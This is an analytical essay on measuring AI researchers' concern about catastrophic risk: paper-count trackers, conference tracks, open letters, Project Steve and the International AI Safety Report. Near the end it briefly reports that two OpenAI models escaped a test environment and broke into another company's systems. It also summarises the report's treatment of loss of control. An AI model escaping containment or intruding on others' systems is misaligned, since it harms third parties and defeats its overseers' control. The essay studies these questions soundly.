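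The Tracker's published results include no measured error rates. ETO did measure its classifier's errors, and the results show how easily error rates can mislead. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand and set some aside for testing. The classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles in the test set, and 73.1% of the articles it labeled as safety were safety articles. Combined with the overall accuracy score ETO reports, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 13%.

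That rate can't apply to AI research in general. If it did, ETO would have found that at least 13% of AI papers were about safety, but it found 2%, for which the formula would give a negative share. The rate was probably so high because the test articles were unusually hard to sort. ETO had drawn some of them from safety workshops and similar sources, and by the same calculation about 31% were real safety articles. A more typical sample would have far fewer papers that resemble safety research without being about it.

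The Tracker's developers would therefore need to hand-label a random sample of papers from each year rather than borrow an error rate from elsewhere. Even hand labels are uncertain. When other researchers independently labeled 256 of ETO's articles, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time.

### Special tracks

Organizers shape the rest of the program more directly, by requesting topics and creating sessions. AAAI ran a special track on AI alignment at its conferences in early 2025 and January 2026, and will run it again in February 2027. In its latest call for papers, AAAI (2026) asks for work on how people can control systems that may surpass human intelligence, and on how to oversee AI that does AI research. Authors choose from 22 keywords, including corrigibility and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

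The track also has its own review criteria, the first being whether a paper addresses a problem central to developing safe AI. This is good evidence of legitimacy, because someone who works on controlling superhuman systems can submit to a major conference without first persuading the reviewers that the subject belongs there.

The AAAI track is weaker evidence of priority. Its stated goal is to present these problems as fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research", so its organizers presumably think the problems don't have that status yet. Fewer people outside the specialty may also review the track's papers, because AAAI doesn't allow papers to move between it and the main track.

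The alignment track's importance depends on the measure. It is one of three technical tracks at the next conference, alongside general research and social impact, but it makes up a much smaller share of the published proceedings. AAAI (2025) has one alignment issue out of 28, which runs to 586 pages, and AAAI (2026) has one out of 48. Computer vision filled 13 issues in 2026.

The drop from one issue in 28 to one in 48 does not mean that interest in alignment fell, because issues vary in length and the main track had nearly twice as many papers under review in 2026 as in 2025. Counting the papers in each track would be a better comparison.

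### Workshops, talks and awards

Volunteers usually propose workshops and social events to the conference organizers. These events show that a group is active and that the organizers are willing to give it a room. The hosts of a safety social at ICLR in 2025 expected at least 150 guests, after similar events at the three main conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew between 150 and 300. That is a good turnout for a specialty, but thousands of people attend these conferences, and some guests may have come out of curiosity.

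Subjects often appear in workshops before they reach the main program. Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes a workshop that accepted 35 papers, five of them on long-term safety and value alignment. That year, the Tracker lists only nine safety papers in the main programs of all three conferences. The workshop defined safety more broadly, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the Tracker clearly omits much of the early interest. Some of the later growth may be work that has moved from workshops into the main program. In that case, the field would have gained real legitimacy, but interest in it would have grown less than the 25-fold rise suggests.

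Talks and panels usually reflect the choices of a few senior people. The 2026 AAAI program included a panel of the association's past presidents, whose topics ranged from the prospects for artificial general intelligence to the possible risks of AI. In the same program, Singh's *Scaling Up AI Alignment* argues that whether society benefits from AI in the long run depends critically on aligning it with human goals. Such appearances make it harder to call the subject taboo, but they don't show how many people in the audience agree.

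Awards are an even narrower signal because a small committee picks a handful of papers each year, so a change from one year to the next means almost nothing. Awards can also be hard to classify. *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2025, studies how similar language models' answers to open-ended questions are. The risk it describes is that AI will make writing and ideas more uniform, which has little to do with extinction, but someone could count it as alignment research because it examines the effects of training on human feedback.

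### Money, fashion and reviewers

Researchers choose subjects for many reasons besides concern, including money, and critics sometimes suggest that rich donors have bought the growth in AI safety. The Tracker provides some evidence on this. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, only about 5% of the total, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. Nearly three quarters of safety papers have no known link to any safety organization or funder on the list. Donors may still have had an indirect effect, for example by paying for the early work that made the subject respectable.

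Fashion probably matters more, because language models became the most exciting subject in AI and much safety research is now research on them. ETO also found that safety papers had been cited 28 times on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. An ambitious student therefore has a reason to write one, whatever they think about catastrophe.

Topic share also misses work published outside the main conferences. Safety researchers publish many reports and forum posts, and ethics researchers have their own conferences. AIES (2026), a conference on AI, ethics and society, invited papers on worker surveillance, the environmental harms of AI and refusal to use AI. A low share for these subjects at ICML would therefore be weak evidence that researchers neglect them.

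Companies' own publications are no easier to compare. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the titles of research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It warns that DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers, while the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from posts on their websites, where each company chooses what to highlight. DeepMind's safety share is therefore probably a better guide to how its researchers spend their time than the other two companies' shares are to how theirs do.

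Reviewers can also push the share up or down. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. Safety made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026. If reviewers accepted 30% of safety papers and 24% of all others, safety would have made up only 6.8% of submissions. With those rates reversed, it would have made up 10.2%. ICLR makes rejected submissions public, so an investigator could find out which case is closer to the truth, and whether reviewers turn down unpopular subjects, as some junior researchers expect.

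### AI-written papers

Until recently, a paper took weeks or months of work, so a count of papers was a rough measure of how much effort researchers put into a subject. AI tools have weakened that connection. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast a person could produce papers, and that it is no longer clear what that limit is. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363.

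Submissions to arXiv kept rising after the cap, reaching a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A paper with several authors counts only towards the limit of the person who uploads it, so five colleagues who write everything together can still post ten papers a month.

The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, while those to other sections doubled. Moderators increasingly see thin work and single studies split into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council and criticized the AI Impacts survey, has said publicly that a relatively small share of authors submits many poor papers. The rise in submissions therefore clearly overstates the growth in interest.

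AI tools probably speed up work on some subjects more than others, which would distort topic share. An AI agent can do much of the work of testing whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, since this requires little more than access to the chatbot and a list of questions. It is much less help with an experiment that needs a robot or several hundred volunteers. Suppose that 8 papers in 100 are about safety, and that AI tools triple the output of safety researchers and double everyone else's. Safety would then account for 24 papers out of 208, and its share would rise from 8% to 11.5% without any researcher changing subject.

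Peer review only partly protects paper counts from growth in submissions, because the conferences have kept their acceptance rates fairly steady and so accept more papers when they receive more. The number accepted each year rose from 2,701 in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025.

Efforts to limit submissions can also distort the counts. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now relies on outside peer review to screen review articles and position papers, but not ordinary research papers. Position papers are where researchers are most likely to argue openly about whether AI is dangerous, so arXiv may carry fewer of these arguments even if researchers are having more of them. A preprint server for the social sciences went further and paused most new papers on AI for 90 days, including theories about AI's future.

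Counting authors would be safer than counting papers. An investigator could calculate the share of a conference's authors in a given year who wrote at least one safety paper. Someone with ten papers would count once, so very prolific authors would not skew the result, but people who use AI to write a single paper on a subject they barely know still could.

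## Signed statements and official reports

Most AI papers don't say whether their authors expect a catastrophe. People who sign an open letter do take a position, usually under their own names, so anyone can check their qualifications. A list of signatures can therefore disprove the claim that no serious researcher holds a view, but it can't show what share of researchers hold it, because organizers seldom record whom they asked and who declined.

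### What the signers agreed to

The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on May 30, 2023. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50%. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signers had compared the priority of the risks, not their size.

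*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. They included more than 100 professors of AI, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. The center confirmed each signature by email or in person and labeled each signer either an AI scientist or another notable figure. Of the first 50 people on its list, 29 are labeled AI scientists. The labels are rough, since Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, is labeled a notable figure.

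One signer, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later co-wrote the review that disputes that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. Those positions are compatible, but they show how little anyone can infer about a researcher's other views from a signature.

Skeptics attacked both the claim and the motives behind it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that month that AI researchers mostly react to such prophecies by facepalming. That is also a claim about the whole field, but LeCun had no count to support it, and the survey by Grace and colleagues five months later is evidence against it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to pose such risks, and that talk of them distracted from near-term harms. In *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning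 was a marketing ploy. An AI company may well gain if people think its products are immensely powerful, but that does not explain well why emeritus professors such as Hinton and Andrew Barto signed.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI, released a more demanding statement. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds, until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities who signed on the first day, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

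The Future of Life Institute now reports 134,015 signatures, but members of the public could sign, and the total doesn't show how many signers were AI researchers. The institute did count researchers separately for an earlier list of AI principles, reporting that 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people signed it.

When a statement combines a warning with a policy, its list of signatories tends to leave out people who accept only the warning. A researcher may fear extinction and still refuse to sign the 2025 statement, for example because a ban looks unenforceable. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. Its supporters also interpreted it differently. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human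 extinction*.

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July 2026, employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They do not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments that some signers added. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

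This list comes closer to having a denominator, since an investigator could divide each company's signatures by its number of employees. A copy made on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic. Not all signers were researchers, as the list includes a recruiter and an account executive. Employees may also have felt some pressure to sign. Anthropic's chief executive was on the list, and OpenAI's said that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But 267 signers withheld their names, so some may have expected public support to harm them.

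### Project Steve and the missing denominator

Even if all 350 signers of the 2023 statement were among the roughly 21,800 authors whom Grace and colleagues identified, the list would prove only that at least 1.6% of those authors held the view. The true share could be anywhere from 1.6% to nearly 100%.

Comparing raw totals is no better, because a tiny minority of a large population can still produce a long list of signatures. A petition against the scientific consensus on climate change has more than 31,000 signatures, about 9,000 of them from people with PhDs by its organizer's count. That is almost 90 times as many as the 2023 AI statement, yet studies find that at least 90% of publishing climate scientists accept the consensus.

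The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, made this point with a joke. The Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design, had been collecting scientists' signatures on a statement. The signers were "skeptical of claims for the ability of random mutation and natural selection" to explain life's complexity, according to *Project Steve* in The Science Creative Quarterly. NCSE responded with a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, could sign.

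According to NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions*, about 1.6% of American men and 0.4% of American women have a suitable name, or roughly 1% of the population. Each signature therefore represents about 100 scientists who would sign if they had the right name. The first 220 Steves implied at least 22,000 supporters, and NCSE's *Project Steve* (2025) reports that the 1,500th brought the estimate to 150,000.

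The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Scientists named Steve think like other scientists.** This is very plausible, since parents choose a name long before the child has a view on evolution.
- **Steves are as common among scientists as in the general population.** They are probably more common, because more scientists are men. If men made up 70% of scientists, 1.24% would qualify and the estimate would fall to about 121,000.
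- **The signers come from the population behind the 1% figure.** Some live in countries where the name is rarer, and each of them represents more than 100 people. NCSE also accepts a few people who go by Steven as a middle name, which pushes the estimate the other way.
- **Other scientists would be as likely to hear about the statement and sign it.** NCSE circulated it quietly to a limited number of people, so many Steves who agreed with it presumably never signed. This is why NCSE says "at least".

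None of these adjustments changes the estimate enough to matter, but 150,000 is a count, not a share of all scientists. The project is more useful for comparing the two sides. In April 2012, NCSE had 1,202 names and the Discovery Institute had 840. Scaling up the Steves gives about 120,000 supporters of evolution, or 143 for every signed doubter. For the two camps to be the same size, supporters would have to be 143 times as likely as doubters to sign.

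The gap widens among people trained in fields close to evolution. David H. Bailey counted 708 such people on NCSE's list and 258 on the other list, which gives a ratio of about 274 to one after scaling.

No comparable pair of lists seems to exist for AI risk. The organizers of a new statement could get a better result by sending it to 1,000 randomly chosen authors, then publishing how many signed, refused and did not reply. Non-response would still make the result uncertain, but readers would know how many people had the chance to sign.

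Scientific societies also take positions, which represent the institution rather than a number of individuals. The National Science Teachers Association's *The Teaching of Evolution*, for example, calls evolution a major unifying concept in science and notes that the National Academies and many other organizations agree. A society's leaders can adopt such a text without polling the members, so it is better evidence of received wisdom than of endorsement. The evidence is much stronger when many societies agree and none of comparable standing objects, as with evolution. The AAAI's survey of opinion about the future of AI, described earlier, is not such a position.

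### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and the United Kingdom commissioned Bengio to chair it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition, published in February 2026. It describes more than 100 experts as contributors, but only about 30 wrote the text, while the others advised or reviewed.

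The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first edition. The chair chooses the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments nominate a separate panel, which comments on drafts.

Bengio included people who do not share the concern. The senior advisers for 2026 include Hinton and Russell, as well as Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil* with Narayanan, was one of the writers.

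The government panel is not a sample of researchers. The members listed by the UK government in July 2025 included professors, France's national coordinator for AI, the chief technology officer of Sony and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ireland's nominee, a research administrator, described the role as a conduit to the country's AI experts. The 2026 edition does not name the United States among the countries with nominees, although UN News (2026) reports that the country has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. A country's place on the panel evidently doesn't depend on how much AI research it does.

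### How the report handles disagreement

Under the 2024 rules, the chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, and panel members can have their differing views noted in a footnote or appendix. The rules do not guarantee writers or senior advisers the same right. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a section called "Differing views", but the 2026 table of contents does not list one. The panel may have agreed this time, or the writers may have reworded the passages that members disliked.

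Bengio and colleagues say that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair. They attribute only one belief to all contributors, which is that the world needs constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI. So we cannot count the 100 experts as people who expect a catastrophe.

The report devotes a section to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. It says some experts think outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and whether people will deploy them where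 they can cause such harm.

This passage usefully outlines the dispute, but "some" and "others" could describe a field divided 10 to 90 or 60 to 40. It cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the opposing view. The writers chose these works as examples, so the ratio doesn't show how the field is divided either.

The report also judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so it wasn't a loss of control as the report defines it. But opinion may have changed since the report came out, and a yearly report can't keep up with such events.

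### Why it is better evidence of legitimacy

More than 30 governments and international bodies nominated people to comment on a report that treats loss of control as a subject for scientific assessment. Well-known skeptics advised on it, and companies including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. A student who wants to study loss of control can point to this when a supervisor calls the subject science fiction. But people could take part without thinking that a catastrophe is likely, and an adviser may have joined to keep exaggerated claims out.

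The report's contents are also limited evidence of how much priority researchers give a risk. Governments commissioned a report on safety before anyone had chosen the writers, so it was bound to discuss dangers. Loss of control was one of 13 risks in the interim edition and is one of eight in the 2026 edition, mainly because the team narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced systems and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Its larger share of the list therefore doesn't show that researchers have become more worried about it.

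Seeking agreement also affects the wording. When believers and skeptics review the same draft, they can most easily agree to say that experts disagree. A claim that remains after such a review deserves some trust, but readers can't tell how many reviewers would have preferred a stronger or weaker one.

The UK government said that the project's principles drew on bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But Geden (2025) describes how IPCC authors and member governments agree on the official summary together, which makes it hard for those governments to disown later. Bengio, who chairs the AI report, can settle a dispute alone. His authority protects the report from a government veto, but readers have to trust a chair who signed both the 2023 and the 2025 statements. An anonymous poll of all the contributors on the chance of losing control would help show how far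 their views differ from the chair's, though not what the wider field thinks.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. Maria Ressa, one of its two chairs, said that the risks to societies, to security and to the human species were already too high. The other chair is Bengio, so the two official reports do not independently confirm each other. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules for the panel and passed a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the panel has not shown its independence and calls on it to publish each member's interests.
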